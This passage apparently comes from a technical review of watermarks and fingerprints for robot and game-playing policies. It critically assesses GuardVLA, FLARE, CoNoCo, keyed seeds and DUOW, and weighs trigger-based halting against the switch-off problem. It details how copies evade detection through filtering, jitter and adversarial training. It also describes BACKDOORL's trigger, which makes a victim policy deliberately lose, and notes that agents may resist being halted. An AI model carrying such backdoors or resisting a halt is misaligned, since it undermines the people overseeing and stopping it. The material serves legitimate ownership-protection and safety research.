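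To mark a model, the owner subtly alters its training images. For two of the three models tested, the owner adds a faint pattern that encodes the six-bit message 010101. For the third, the owner warps the images slightly. The correct actions stay the same, so the robot still learns its normal job. The owner also trains two comparison models, one on clean images and one on images with other, random messages.

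The owner then trains two modules for reading the mark, a replacement projector and a classifier. The training pushes the replacement projector to produce different outputs in the marked model than in the other two. If $v_c$, $v_r$ and $v_w$ are its outputs in the clean, random-message and marked models, and $d$ is the distance between two outputs after scaling them to length 1, the penalty is

$$\max\left(0,\; d(v_c, v_r) - d(v_c, v_w) + 0.5\right)$$

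The penalty is zero when the distance between the marked and clean models' outputs is at least 0.5 greater than the distance between the random-message and clean models' outputs. The classifier learns to estimate the probability that a model carries the mark.

To test a suspect model, the owner first checks that it can still do its job. The owner then swaps in the two modules and averages the classifier's probabilities to get the identification confidence. The swap disconnects the action head, so the test can't make the robot do anything odd.

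The researchers tested GuardVLA on simulated robot-arm tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each success rate below comes from 500 attempts, 50 on each of ten tasks. The last row averages success over four groups of tasks.

| Robot model | Task group | Success, unmarked | Success, marked | Confidence, marked | Confidence, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100.00% | 0.01% |
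| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 96.6% | 96.2% | 99.72% | 0.00% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.2% | 99.4% | 100.00% | 0.60% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 94.4% | 91.8% | 99.99% | 0.00% |
| VLA-Adapter | Spatial | 95.2% | 95.4% | 99.94% | 0.12% |
| VLA-Adapter | Goal | 97.2% | 96.8% | 99.85% | 0.50% |
| VLA-Adapter | Object | 98.6% | 98.4% | 100.00% | 0.04% |
| VLA-Adapter | Long | 89.8% | 93.4% | 99.90% | 0.01% |
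| π0.5 | All four | 95.9% | 96.9% | 99.85% | 0.03% |

The paper's text gives the confidence as "above 99.9%" for the first two marked models and below 0.1% for unmarked ones, but its table includes values as low as 99.72% for marked models and as high as 0.60% for unmarked ones. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion. Success rates were not consistently lower for the marked models. The drop of 2.8 points on OpenVLA-OFT's Spatial tasks is larger than chance would usually produce in 500 attempts. However, the unmarked models were official releases from other training runs, so the mark may not be the cause.

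A more serious concern is that the classifier may learn to recognise something other than the mark, as evidently happened when the researchers used only a classifier, without the replacement projector. It gave 99.90% confidence to the marked model, but also 98.01% to an official clean model it had not been trained on. The full version gave a clean model 0.01% in the same comparison, so the replacement projector fixed the problem there.

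However, the researchers tested the full version on only a few independently trained models. Each confidence figure averages 5,000 classifier outputs from a single model, and the proposed threshold is based only on scores from the clean and random-message models. The detector also needs careful tuning. For VLA-Adapter, some weightings of the two training objectives raised the confidence for clean models, and others raised it for models with different messages.

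### How much change GuardVLA survived

Sun and colleagues retrained a marked model from the Long tasks on the Spatial ones, using images without the pattern. Its success rate on the new tasks rose to about 99%, and identification confidence stayed near 100% throughout. Confidence also stayed near 100% when they retrained a model to use one camera view instead of two, although the success rate levelled off at 85% to 87%.

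They then altered the marked OpenVLA-OFT model for the Spatial tasks in three other ways. Storing each weight in four bits reduced the model's success rate from 96.8% to 86.4%. The success rate was 93.2% after distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, and 86.6% after further training that also penalised the detector's response. Identification confidence stayed at 100.0% in all three cases.

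The distillation result is weaker than it looks because the student started as an exact copy of the marked model. It then trained for only 400 steps, compared with 150,000 for the original marking, and at no more than a tenth of the original peak learning rate. The experiment shows that the mark survives a little more training towards the same outputs, but not that a new network would pick up the mark by imitation.

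The researchers also give a condition under which the mark must survive retraining. Suppose retraining uses stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Let $\eta_t$ be the learning rate at step $t$ and $g_t$ the gradient. If no gradient is longer than $G$, and the learning rates add up to at most $S$, then the weights can't move further than

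$$\|\theta_T - \theta_w\| \le \sum_t \eta_t \|g_t\| \le GS$$

Here $\theta_w$ stands for the marked weights and $\theta_T$ for the weights after $T$ steps. The second part of the argument concerns the detector's score, the log-odds that the model is marked. Suppose the marked model scores at least $\Delta$ higher on average than the clean and random-message models, and moving the weights by one unit changes the score by at most $L$. The mark then stays detectable if

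$$L\,G\,S < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

A confidence of 99.9% corresponds to a score of about 6.9, and 0.1% to about −6.9. The difference, $\Delta$, is roughly 13.8, so the marked model's score could fall by 6.9 before the confidence reached 50%.

The condition explains why a large margin helps, but an owner can't use it to work out how much retraining is safe, because the paper gives no values for $G$ or $L$. The condition also assumes the worst case, in which every step moves the weights in the same direction. The proof assumes that the detection threshold is no higher than halfway between the average scores, and it excludes retraining aimed at the detector. The learning rates in the distillation test add up to about 0.016, compared with at least 50 in the original marking, so it isn't surprising that the mark survived.

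Large robot models may forget less than small policies, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports. But *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) finds severe forgetting after plain fine-tuning on a series of real-world demonstrations, and argues that existing tests overestimate how well these models retain their skills. Neither result shows whether GuardVLA's mark would survive retraining, because a model could lose a skill and keep the mark, or the reverse. Still, all of GuardVLA's tests were simulated, and real robot data might change the weights in ways that those tests didn't.

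### Why an imitation leaves the mark behind

An imitator trains a new network to choose the same actions as the marked policy in the states that it recorded. If $d$ is the distribution of those states, $\pi$ the marked policy and $\pi'$ the imitation, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\left[\, \ell\big(\pi'(s), \pi(s)\big) \,\right]$$

where $\ell$ measures the disagreement between the two policies in one state. The secret states of 2019 never occur in ordinary operation, so they have zero probability under $d$. The imitation can answer them in any way at all without changing the result. Its answers will depend on its starting weights and on how it extends its ordinary behaviour to unfamiliar inputs.

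*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) points out that a mark's survival depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student learns to reproduce and on what the owner can later inspect. A student that copies a network's internal features might pick up a mark stored there. Most thieves without the network's file would see only its actions, and a student trained on those alone might not pick up the mark.

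### Early experiments with imitated policies

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, a companion to their watermark paper, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) imitated CartPole policies trained with DQN, A2C and PPO2. They recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of each, equivalent to two, five or ten full episodes. The imitator first learned from the recording. Its training error included a penalty whenever the recorded action didn't score higher than the alternative by a set margin. The imitator then practised CartPole and learned from the rewards.

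After 100,000 training steps, the imitators were still not playing optimally. The researchers wanted to know whether an imitation could help an attacker find small input changes that would mislead the original policy. For the DQN policy, an imitation based on 5,000 recorded steps produced about 175 successful changes per 500-step episode, while one based on 1,000 steps produced about 3. This suggests that longer recordings gave closer imitations, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't measure how often the imitators agreed with the originals. They also didn't test whether a watermark carried over.

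The same paper proposes a defence, also untested, in which the policy sometimes chooses at random among actions that would lower its reward only slightly. The inequality in the printed algorithm is reversed, so the algorithm would exclude these actions and allow the ones that lower the reward more.

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* tested how well a policy's actions reveal the algorithm that trained it. Its copying method starts by identifying that algorithm. The researchers trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 action sequences from each policy, 12,500 in all. They then trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from the actions alone. On CartPole, the network's accuracy averaged 82.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. It was most accurate on PPO, at 99%, and least accurate on ACER, at 54%.

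The researchers split these sequences at random into training and test sets, so sequences from the same policy could be in both, which may have inflated the classifier's results. But the classifier also averaged 72% to 80% on policies trained with different settings or an extra layer, so it had learned more than patterns specific to particular policies.

In the second stage, two networks train against each other. One learns to imitate the target, and the other learns to distinguish the imitation's behaviour from the target's. The researchers repeated this until an imitation earned the same reward as the target. For a PPO policy on CartPole, the action probabilities of the imitation and the target were very close in 97% of states. A policy trained independently with the same algorithm differed much more from the target. Imitations that used the wrong algorithm rarely earned high rewards.

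The researchers then recreated the 2019 watermark, training three marked CartPole policies with each of DQN, PPO and A2C. The imitations balanced the pole as well as the originals but behaved quite differently in the watermark environment. This is the most direct evidence that imitation does not copy the 2019 watermark, although it comes from only nine marked policies on one simple task.

The experiment also shows that PPO and A2C policies can carry the mark, which extends the 2019 results. But these policies scored lower than the DQN policies in the watermark environment because they sometimes draw a wrong action at random.

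The second stage of imitation takes about as much work as training a new policy, and it requires an environment to train the imitation in. For CartPole, a thief would save almost no work by imitating. Imitation makes more sense when the target's behaviour depends on something the thief can't easily get, such as a well-designed reward or private training data.

### Marks that an imitator might inherit

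An imitation can inherit a mark only if the mark appears in the recorded behaviour in a pattern regular enough to learn. Liu and colleagues tested this by training new robot models on the behaviour of marked ones. Their usual mark, hidden in the random numbers from which the model generates its movements, disappeared, with detection scores of 0.504 and 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. They also tried a version in which the robot's current state selects one of a small set of fixed adjustments, so that similar situations produce the same slight bias. That version scored between 0.74 and 0.87 after imitation. However, unlike the usual mark, it is not perfectly disguised, and it has far fewer possible keys.

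Zhang and colleagues designed DUOW, their method of marking a router (the language model that assigns subtasks to other agents), for imitators who learn from activity logs. Its rating module considers how well each agent's description fits the subtask and how busy and slow the agent is. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two highest ratings, the choice can carry one bit of the mark when

$$s_1 - s_2 < \lambda (s_1 - s_2) + \alpha (1 - s_1)^2$$

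With the default values, $\lambda = \alpha = 0.5$, this simplifies to $s_1 - s_2 < (1 - s_1)^2$. If the best candidate is rated 0.6, the runner-up has to be within 0.16 of that, and if the best is rated 0.9, within 0.01. The method therefore rarely overrides a strong first choice.

To write a message bit, the method sorts the two candidates by their ID codes, which puts one in position 0 and the other in position 1. It then chooses a position by combining the message bit with a pseudo-random bit generated from the secret key and the step number. An owner with the key can reverse this and read the message from the log.

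With the default settings, about 68% of choices carried a bit, and task success stayed at or very near its normal level. With $\lambda = \alpha = 1$, the condition holds however far apart the two candidates are, unless the best has a perfect rating, and success was still 99.13% of normal. This suggests that the runner-up was nearly always good enough in these benchmarks. A system whose agents have more distinct abilities might do worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may offer no choices that can carry the mark.

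In a test of imitation, two smaller language models were trained on the marked router's logs. On tasks from those logs, the imitations reproduced most of the mark. The paper's text gives a rate above 95% for all models, but its table has figures as low as 85.07% for DUOW. The rate was far lower on new tasks. When 60% of choices carried watermark bits, one imitation reached 27.59% on a benchmark of software tools and 37.29% on a database benchmark, compared with 9.86% and 6.90% for AgentMark, a rival watermark.

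These rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define precisely what they measure. A router that picked between the two candidates at random would get about half of the individual bits right, so a figure of 28% or 37% must measure something stricter. The paper also reports no results for an imitation of an unmarked router, which would show how much of the apparent mark is coincidence. On one benchmark, the rate on new tasks fell from 29.09% to 10.91% when the share of marked choices rose from 50% to 60%, although the paper states that the rate rises with the number of marked choices.

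Little of the mark carries over, possibly because the pseudo-random bit depends on the step number and the key rather than the subtask. An imitator can memorise which agent the router chose for one job, but it has little basis for guessing the marked choice for a new one. An owner could get around this by testing the suspect on jobs its operator already sent to the original system, since those are the ones the operator could have recorded.

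An imitator could in principle also inherit the 2021 mark of Chen and colleagues by recording the altered actions and learning them. But an imitation could agree closely with the original in 97% of states and still fail to match it in any of the six states in a CartPole sequence.

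## Can a copy be recognised without a trigger?

An owner can recognise a copy without training the policy to respond to a secret trigger. FLARE, a method from 2023, looks for weaknesses that a trained policy already has. Two newer methods leave the network unchanged and hide a key in the random numbers the policy uses to act. All three recognised unaltered copies well in tests, but a thief can sometimes defeat them easily, and none of them lets the owner stop a running agent.

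### Finding a policy's own weak spots

A tiny change to a network's input can make it choose a different action. Tekgul and Asokan built FLARE on earlier evidence that such changes often work less well on policies trained independently for the same task. If a change misleads the owner's policy and its copies but not independent policies, it can serve as a fingerprint.

FLARE searches for masks. A mask is a fixed pattern of small changes that the tester can add to any input. In the experiments, which used Atari games, a mask could change each input value by at most 0.05, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. The search looks for a mask $r$ that makes this quantity large:

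$$\mathcal{L}_V(s+r) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i(s)\,\mathcal{L}_i(s+r)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(s+r)$ measures how unlikely a policy is, in the altered state $s+r$, to take the action it would take in the unaltered state $s$. The subscript $V$ stands for the owner's policy and $i$ for one of $n$ independent policies. $m_i(s)$ is 1 if policy $i$ and the owner's policy choose the same action in $s$, and 0 otherwise. A mask therefore scores higher for misleading the owner's policy and lower for misleading the others. FLARE makes each candidate mask by averaging the best direction of change over 100 states from a recorded game.

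FLARE keeps a candidate mask only if it changes the action of the owner's policy in at least 80% of states and independent policies respond to it differently. But the formula for the second condition uses only the independent policy that agrees least with the owner's, so a mask could pass even if four of five independent policies responded to it exactly as the owner's does. Using the policy that agrees most would be safer.

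To test a suspect policy, the tester lets it play normally, then adds a mask to its input for 40 consecutive steps, starting at a random moment. The owner's policy receives the same altered inputs. The tester then measures action agreement, which is the share of these steps on which the two policies choose the same action. Agreement of 50% or more counts as a vote for copying. The tester repeats this with ten masks in ten episodes and calls the suspect a copy if more than half of the votes are for copying. These games have four actions, so two policies acting at random would agree on 25% of steps.

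Wang tested a forerunner of this method in *Security and Ownership Verification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that, in some cases, agreement differed by up to 50% between copies and independent policies. Unlike the 2019 and 2021 watermarks, the method doesn't require the tester to control the agent's states, because a mask only alters what the agent sees during its usual job.

### What FLARE caught and what it missed

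Tekgul and Asokan trained six owners' policies, one for each combination of three algorithms (A2C, DQN and PPO) and two games (Pong and MsPacman). For each owner's policy, they also trained five independent policies, 30 in all. Unaltered copies had an agreement close to 1, and no independent policy received a majority of votes.

The second result doesn't show how often FLARE would wrongly identify a new, independently trained policy as a copy when it uses the owner's algorithm, which is probably the hardest case. The independent policies in the comparison that used this algorithm were the same ones FLARE had used to make the masks, so the masks were already designed not to identify them as copies. All the other policies in the comparison were trained with different algorithms.

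Adding the masks reduced the agents' performance by about 2% in Pong and 22% in MsPacman. (The paper's main text swaps the two games.) These percentages are measured on a scale from the policy's normal score down to the score it would get by always choosing the worst action. The table below uses the same scale for a selection of altered copies.

| Copy | Alteration | Agreement | Votes for copying | Performance lost |
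|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 200 episodes of fine-tuning | 0.90 | 9 of 10 | none |
| Pong, A2C | 75% of connections pruned, then fine-tuning | 0.67 | 6 of 10 | none |
| MsPacman, A2C | 200 episodes of fine-tuning | 0.62 | 6 of 10 | none |
| MsPacman, PPO | 100 episodes of fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0 of 10 | 40% |
| Pong, DQN | adversarial training | 0.04 | 0 of 10 | none |
| MsPacman, DQN | adversarial training, final version | 0.29 | 4 of 10 | 39% |

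Tekgul and Asokan don't count a missed copy as a failure if the thief's alteration reduces the policy's performance by at least 40%. The fine-tuned PPO policy for MsPacman only just meets that condition.

FLARE's masks survive fine-tuning partly because they change the input by nearly as much as is permitted. Tekgul and Asokan also tried masks that change the input as little as possible. After they fine-tuned the Pong DQN, those masks gave an agreement of 0.12, compared with 0.92 for FLARE's, in states where the copy otherwise still acted like the original.

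Adversarial training is a bigger problem because it teaches a policy to keep choosing the same action when its input changes slightly, which removes the weakness that FLARE relies on. In Pong, a thief could escape detection this way without losing any performance. The agreement of 0.04 is far below the chance level of 0.25 because the masks still misled the owner's policy, while the adversarially trained copy kept playing sensibly.

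In MsPacman, the best version saved during adversarial training played better than the original and still received six votes. But the final version avoided detection with a performance loss of 39%, just under the limit of 40%, so FLARE failed there too by its designers' own standard. The owner can respond by adversarially training the policy before looking for fingerprints. When a thief repeated the training on such a policy in Pong, the copies still received eight or nine votes. But this requires the owner to change how the policy is trained, and avoiding that is one of the attractions of a fingerprint.

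The researchers also tested false claims. They made masks from an accuser's policy, left out the steps that stop masks from working on other people's policies, and tried to use them to claim someone else's policy. At the normal mask size, this worked only for PPO on Pong, where agreement averaged 0.56. With masks twice as large, the false claim on PPO on Pong won seven of ten votes. A judge could limit the mask size. The usual check on independent policies would also expose the claim, since the independent PPO policies also averaged 0.56 agreement.

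FLARE works only for policies that choose from a short list of actions, so most robot policies would need a different version. Nobody knows yet whether an imitation inherits the original policy's weaknesses. Tekgul and Asokan tried to make imitations with the method from *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, but the imitations played too badly to be worth testing.

### Hiding a key in a robot's wobble

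Colored Noise Coherency (CoNoCo), which Amir and colleagues introduced in December 2025, lets an owner test a robot just by watching it. Many robot policies trained by reinforcement learning add a little randomness to their commands:

$$a_k = \mu(o_k) + \Sigma(o_k)\,\epsilon_k$$

Here $o_k$ is what the robot observes at step $k$, $\mu$ is the average command for that observation, $\Sigma$ sets the amount of variation, and $\epsilon_k$ is random Gaussian noise. Normally, the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. CoNoCo instead generates the noise from a secret number and uses a filter to concentrate it in a secret frequency band, for example fluctuations that repeat about once or twice a second.

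The replacement does not change the probability of any individual action. Every filtered value is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian values, so it is also Gaussian, and the program rescales it to the original variance. The replacement does change the relationship between successive actions, because the noise at one step now depends partly on earlier noise. In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, for example, noise in the 1.2 to 2.49 Hz band interfered with the policy, and the researchers had to switch to 0.1 to 1.5 Hz.

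The band helps the mark survive the distortion between the robot's commands and the movement that a camera records. If the robot responds in a roughly linear and unchanging way, each frequency gets weaker and later but doesn't turn into another frequency. Coherency measures how consistently two signals vary together at a frequency $f$, whatever their relative size and however long the (constant) delay:

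$$C_{WG}(f) = \frac{S_{WG}(f)}{\sqrt{S_{WW}(f)\,S_{GG}(f)}}$$

$W$ is the keyed noise and $G$ is the recorded movement. $S_{WW}$ and $S_{GG}$ are their power at that frequency, and $S_{WG}$ measures how they vary together. The size of $C_{WG}$ ranges from 0, when the signals are unrelated, to 1, when the keyed noise fully explains the movement.

In practice the robot is also going somewhere, and the camera adds errors. Let SINR (the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio) be the power of the mark in the recording divided by the power of everything else at the same frequency. Then

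$$|C_{WG}(f)|^2 = \frac{\text{SINR}(f)}{\text{SINR}(f)+1}$$

The right-hand side is the mark's share of the total power. If the mark is as strong as everything else combined, SINR is 1, the share is one half, and the coherency is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

The owner may not know exactly how many decisions the robot makes per second. The detector therefore tries a range of rates, stretches the keyed noise to fit each one, averages the coherency over the band and keeps the best score. An extra step can align the two signals if the recording starts when the robot is already moving.

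### How well can a camera detect it?

Amir and colleagues ran their real-world test on a small wheeled robot, the RoboMaster, which drove to random points on a floor. They collected 40 runs of 50 seconds, each covering about 1,000 decisions. The mark was among the easiest to detect of the four kinds they compared, and marked robots did the task as well as unmarked ones.

That test used motion capture, which tracks a robot with several cameras. The tests from ordinary single-camera video used simulated robots: one that steers around a flat area, the pendulum, and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Detection was close to perfect over 100 runs of each. It still worked when the viewing angle changed a lot, but nothing ever blocked the view, as something often would in a warehouse or on a street.

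A mark also has to identify the policy's owner. An alternative mark made of pure sine waves was about as easy to detect as CoNoCo, but its detector, unlike CoNoCo's, often responded to the wrong key as well.

However, the researchers compared the marked policies only with the same policies without the mark, so the results don't give a false accusation rate for policies that other people trained. The researchers also tuned the methods by hand on tasks from the same set, including a few dozen attempts on one of them, which may have made detection look somewhat better than it would be on a new robot.

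CoNoCo works only for policies that act with some randomness, and many policies don't. In *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*, Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026) add a little noise to a deterministic policy. This did not detectably reduce performance in two simulated tasks, but in a game of three-a-side football the scoring rate fell from 1.00 to 0.88 with ordinary noise and 0.90 with keyed noise. The added randomness seems to have caused the drop, since keyed noise did no worse than ordinary noise.

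### Removing the noise

A thief who works out the secret band can filter it out of the commands. Amir and colleagues argue that this would damage the policy, because the filter would also remove useful movements in the band. They support this with an artificial signal that has 60% of its content in the band. But they also recommend choosing a band that contains little of the robot's own movement, since this makes the mark easier to detect. Filtering out such a band would do little damage to the policy.

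Even when the band overlaps with useful movement, filtering it out can do only modest damage to the robot's performance. Chang and colleagues used CoNoCo to send one of eight possible messages in a simulated navigation task. A filter reduced the share of messages that the observer read correctly from 100% to 22.5%, where guessing would give 12.5%. The robot's average distance from its goal rose by only 4.3%. Liu and colleagues tested a related mark made of sine waves and found that a filter removed about 90% of the owner's detection score with only a small change to the commands.

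Adding random noise is a less reliable way to hide the mark. In a simulated spacecraft landing, Chang and colleagues added noise slightly weaker than the mark itself. The observer still read every message, and the share of successful landings fell from 79.2% to 6.8%.

Researchers also disagree about jamming. Amir and colleagues claim that nobody can cancel the mark without the key, because any signal the thief adds would be independent of it. Chang and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the CoNoCo paper, are less sure. Filtered noise is partly predictable from its recent past, so a program could in principle learn to predict some of it and counteract it, though nobody has tried this yet.

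A thief who can edit the program that draws the random numbers can simply go back to ordinary noise or drop the noise altogether. CoNoCo is therefore more useful against someone who can run the owner's software but not edit it, or for a regulator checking that a robot runs an approved policy.

### Hiding a key where generation starts

Newer robot models often generate movement from a long list of random numbers, called a seed, which they turn into a chunk of commands for the next few moments. The seed is a better place to hide the key, and Liu and colleagues use it for this. Their method doesn't require the owner to train anything into the model before release, whereas Sun and colleagues' GuardVLA does.

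If $z$ is an ordinary random seed and $r$ is a list of numbers generated from the secret key, the marked seed is

$$z_{\text{marked}} = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\; z + \beta\, r$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the mark. Every number in $z$ and $r$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two lists are independent. Multiplying a random number by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so the variance of each number in the marked seed is

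$$(1-\beta^2)\cdot 1 + \beta^2 \cdot 1 = 1$$

The sum of two independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. A marked seed therefore looks like any other to anyone without the key, and the movements it produces should look unmarked too. A thief has no frequency band to find, because the model scrambles the seed when turning it into commands.

In the experiments, $\beta$ was 1, so the keyed numbers replaced the random ones entirely instead of being mixed with them. The replacement happened in up to five chunks per run, and the key also determined which chunks. Each run had its own identifier, which made the keyed numbers different every time.

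The disguise is less certain than the proof suggests, for two reasons. First, according to the experimental set-up, the keyed numbers contain four tones between 1 and 2 Hz. If they contain nothing else, the numbers within a seed are related to one another, a case the proof doesn't cover. Second, with $\beta = 1$, a marked chunk depends only on the key, the run's identifier, the chunk's position and what the robot observes. Someone who could reuse an identifier and resend the same camera images might notice that some chunks repeat exactly while others vary. The researchers didn't test this.

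### Working back from the commands to the seed

The owner never sees the suspect's seed, so the detector has to work it out from the recorded motor commands. It searches for a seed that would make the owner's own model produce the same commands:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \left[ \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\big\|F(z) - y\big\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|z\|^2 \right]$$

$F(z)$ is the part of the model's output that reaches the motors when it starts from seed $z$, and $y$ is the recording. The first term penalises a poor match, and $\sigma$ sets how closely the commands have to agree. The second penalises seeds with numbers so large that Gaussian noise would rarely produce them. This second term matters because many of the model's outputs never reach the motors, so many different seeds could match the same recording.

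The detector then multiplies each number in the recovered seed by the matching number from the key and adds up the results. A large total suggests that the suspect used this key. To judge what counts as large, the detector repeats the calculation with 32 wrong keys. It also adds up the evidence from several runs.

Combining runs makes a big difference. Let $d'$ be the gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked runs, measured in standard deviations. If the runs are independent, then with $n$ of them

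$$d'(n) = \sqrt{n}\; d'(1)$$

In the hardest setting, a single marked run scored higher than a single unmarked one about 85% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.5 standard deviations between the marked and unmarked averages. With groups of 16 runs, the gap grows to about 5.9 standard deviations. A threshold with 1% false positives is about 2.3 standard deviations above the unmarked average, so almost every group of 16 marked runs should exceed it.

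The measurements are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues tested two models on simulated tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots. π0.5 converts images and instructions directly into commands, while LingBot-VA first predicts how the scene will change.

| Model and robot | Task success, unmarked | Task success, marked | Marked run outscores unmarked run | Detection from 16 runs at 1% false positives |
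|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, one arm | 94% | 96% | 100% | 1.00 |
| LingBot-VA, two arms | 57% | 53% | 100% | 1.00 |
| π0.5, one arm | 96% | 96% | 90% | 1.00 |
| π0.5, two arms | 50% | 57% | 85% | 1.00 |

The 1% false positive rate is based on wrong keys. When the researchers applied the same threshold to runs without a mark, the rate was 1% or lower in three of the four settings, but 2.4% for LingBot-VA with two arms. They didn't test models from other developers. Because the key is random, an unrelated model should match it only by chance, but the 2.4% shows that an unmarked robot's movements can still resemble the keyed pattern more often than expected.

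A stricter threshold would help here. For π0.5 with one arm, Liu and colleagues found a threshold that only 1 in 1,000 wrong keys could pass, while the right key scored more than three times as high on average. They also estimated thresholds for one in a million and one in a billion, but these come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data.

### Where the keyed seed fails

A thief can hide the mark by smoothing the robot's commands or adding small random changes (jitter). For π0.5 with one arm, the strongest smoothing cut the detection rate to 2% with 16 runs and 9% with 64 runs. The strongest jitter cut it to 5% with 16 runs and 17% with 64. The robot still succeeded at about 95% of its tasks, so the thief would lose almost no performance. By the square-root rule, the owner would need roughly 800 runs to detect 95% of copies under the strongest smoothing.

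Under milder versions of both attacks, 64 runs were enough to detect the mark every time. No smoothing or jitter setting affected detection for LingBot-VA, whose seeds are much easier to recover. Delaying the commands disrupted detection until the detector also searched for the delay.

Pruning 30% of the weights in the part of π0.5 that produces actions reduced detection to 56% for the two-armed robot, though detection again reached 100% with 64 runs. Light fine-tuning didn't reduce detection from 16 runs in any setting. However, all the altered models still got their seeds from the owner's program. As with CoNoCo, someone who can replace that program can remove the mark without changing the network.

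An imitation similarly loses the mark because it draws its own seeds. Liu and colleagues accept this limit of their method because a thief would still have to pay for data and computing to train an imitation.

Keyed seeds are much better than trigger sequences for tracing a leak, because an owner can give each customer a different key without training another model. With 33 possible keys, 16 runs were enough to identify the right one every time in all four settings. With only one run of π0.5, the right key ranked first in 44% of cases with one arm and 23% with two. Compression also made tracing harder. For the pruned two-armed π0.5, the right key ranked first in 54% of cases with 16 runs and 96% with 64.

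### Identifying a machine doesn't stop it

CoNoCo and keyed seeds carry information from a robot to an observer. Chang and colleagues used this approach to send messages about where each robot was heading. They gave each possible message its own keyed noise, and the observer checked which noise best matched the robot's movement. Four real RoboMasters together sent eight bits in ten seconds, and the observer read all eight correctly in each of 20 runs.

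None of this lets the observer send anything to the agent. A regulator could film a delivery robot, identify the policy and perhaps learn its destination, but would need some other way to stop the robot. Old footage could also mislead the regulator, because a recording of a valid message still appears valid. Chang and colleagues suggest changing the keyed noise over time to prevent this.

FLARE feeds masks into the policy, but they only make it act wrongly, and the owner can't choose a safe response. With a trigger sequence, the owner decides during training how the policy should respond to the secret states, and that response could in principle be to stop.

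| | Trigger sequence (Behzadan and Hsu) | FLARE (Tekgul and Asokan) | CoNoCo (Amir and colleagues) | Keyed seeds (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | query access, in an artificial environment | query access, during ordinary work | observation-only access | permission to run the robot and record its motor commands |
| Retraining needed | yes | no, unless the owner wants protection against adversarial training | no | no |
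| Change to ordinary behaviour | none intended | none outside the test | each action keeps its odds, but successive actions become related | none in theory |
| Separate key for each licensee | possible, but each needs its own trained policy | no | possible, by changing the secret number | yes, tested with 33 keys |
| Could carry a command to the agent | in principle, but untested | no | no | no |

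## How could a trigger stop a running agent?

To stop a running agent with a trigger, someone would have to get the trigger into the agent's input, and the agent would then have to stop safely and stay stopped. The 2019 watermark doesn't provide for any of this, and no published experiment appears to have used a trained-in trigger to bring a running agent to a safe halt. On a machine the owner controls, an ordinary emergency stop is simpler and more dependable. The trigger's one possible advantage is that it is copied along with the policy, including onto machines the owner can't reach.

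### What the 2019 paper proposed

Behzadan and Hsu discuss this idea in one paragraph at the end of their paper. They start from the switch-off problem, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and others, 2016). If an agent's objective gives no weight to its users' demands that it halt, its best policy may be to prevent anything that would halt it, including attempts to turn it off. Behzadan and Hsu suggest using their method to build halting or debug modes into the policy, to be triggered by a set sequence of observations. They don't describe the halting behaviour or explain how the sequence would reach a running agent, and they report no test.

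The trigger would not stop the paper's CartPole policy, because neither CartPole nor the watermark environment has an action for stopping. If someone replaced a running cart's readings with secret states 1 to 4, the policy would push right, left, right and left, whatever the real pole was doing, and then go back to balancing when the real readings returned. If the false readings continued, the pole would eventually fall, because nothing would correct its lean.

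The proposal also conflates two problems. One is that people need a way to halt the agent, which a trigger might provide. The other is the switch-off problem, which concerns an agent that has a reason to resist being halted, and a trigger doesn't remove that reason.

### Getting the trigger into the agent's input

All four secret states put the cart beyond the point where an episode ends, so a working cart never produces them. Somebody would have to inject them into the sensor feed, and anyone with that access could usually overwrite the motor commands or cut the power instead. The policy would also get no information about its surroundings during the injection. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second and moves at one metre a second would travel 20 centimetres without that information during a four-state sequence.

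The alternative is a trigger that the agent can perceive through its usual inputs. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes an attack on policies for competitive games, in which the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent. The victim policy plays to win until the opponent makes those moves, then plays to lose as quickly as possible. An owner could similarly train a camera-guided robot to respond to a series of coloured lights or to the movements of another robot.

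But a trigger that can appear while the agent is working is no longer isolated from the agent's normal task. In theory, that isolation kept the 2019 watermark from reducing the agent's performance.

A physical trigger can also appear by accident, which matters more for stopping an agent than for testing ownership. An owner who tests one suspect policy can accept a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. But a robot that makes 20 decisions a second makes about 1.7 million a day, so the same chance of a false trigger at every step would stop it nearly twice a day. If each light in a sequence had a one-in-ten chance of appearing by accident, independently of the others, the owner would need nine lights to reduce false stops to about one every 19 months. Real coincidences are often related (the same set of traffic lights repeats all day), so the sequence would probably have to be longer.

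### Staying stopped

A policy without memory resumes its task as soon as the trigger disappears. To keep the agent stopped, the system has to record that the trigger appeared. The network itself could do this, or a latch could. A latch is a small, separate piece of software that stores one bit until somebody resets it. If the trigger consists of several signals, checking their order also requires memory.

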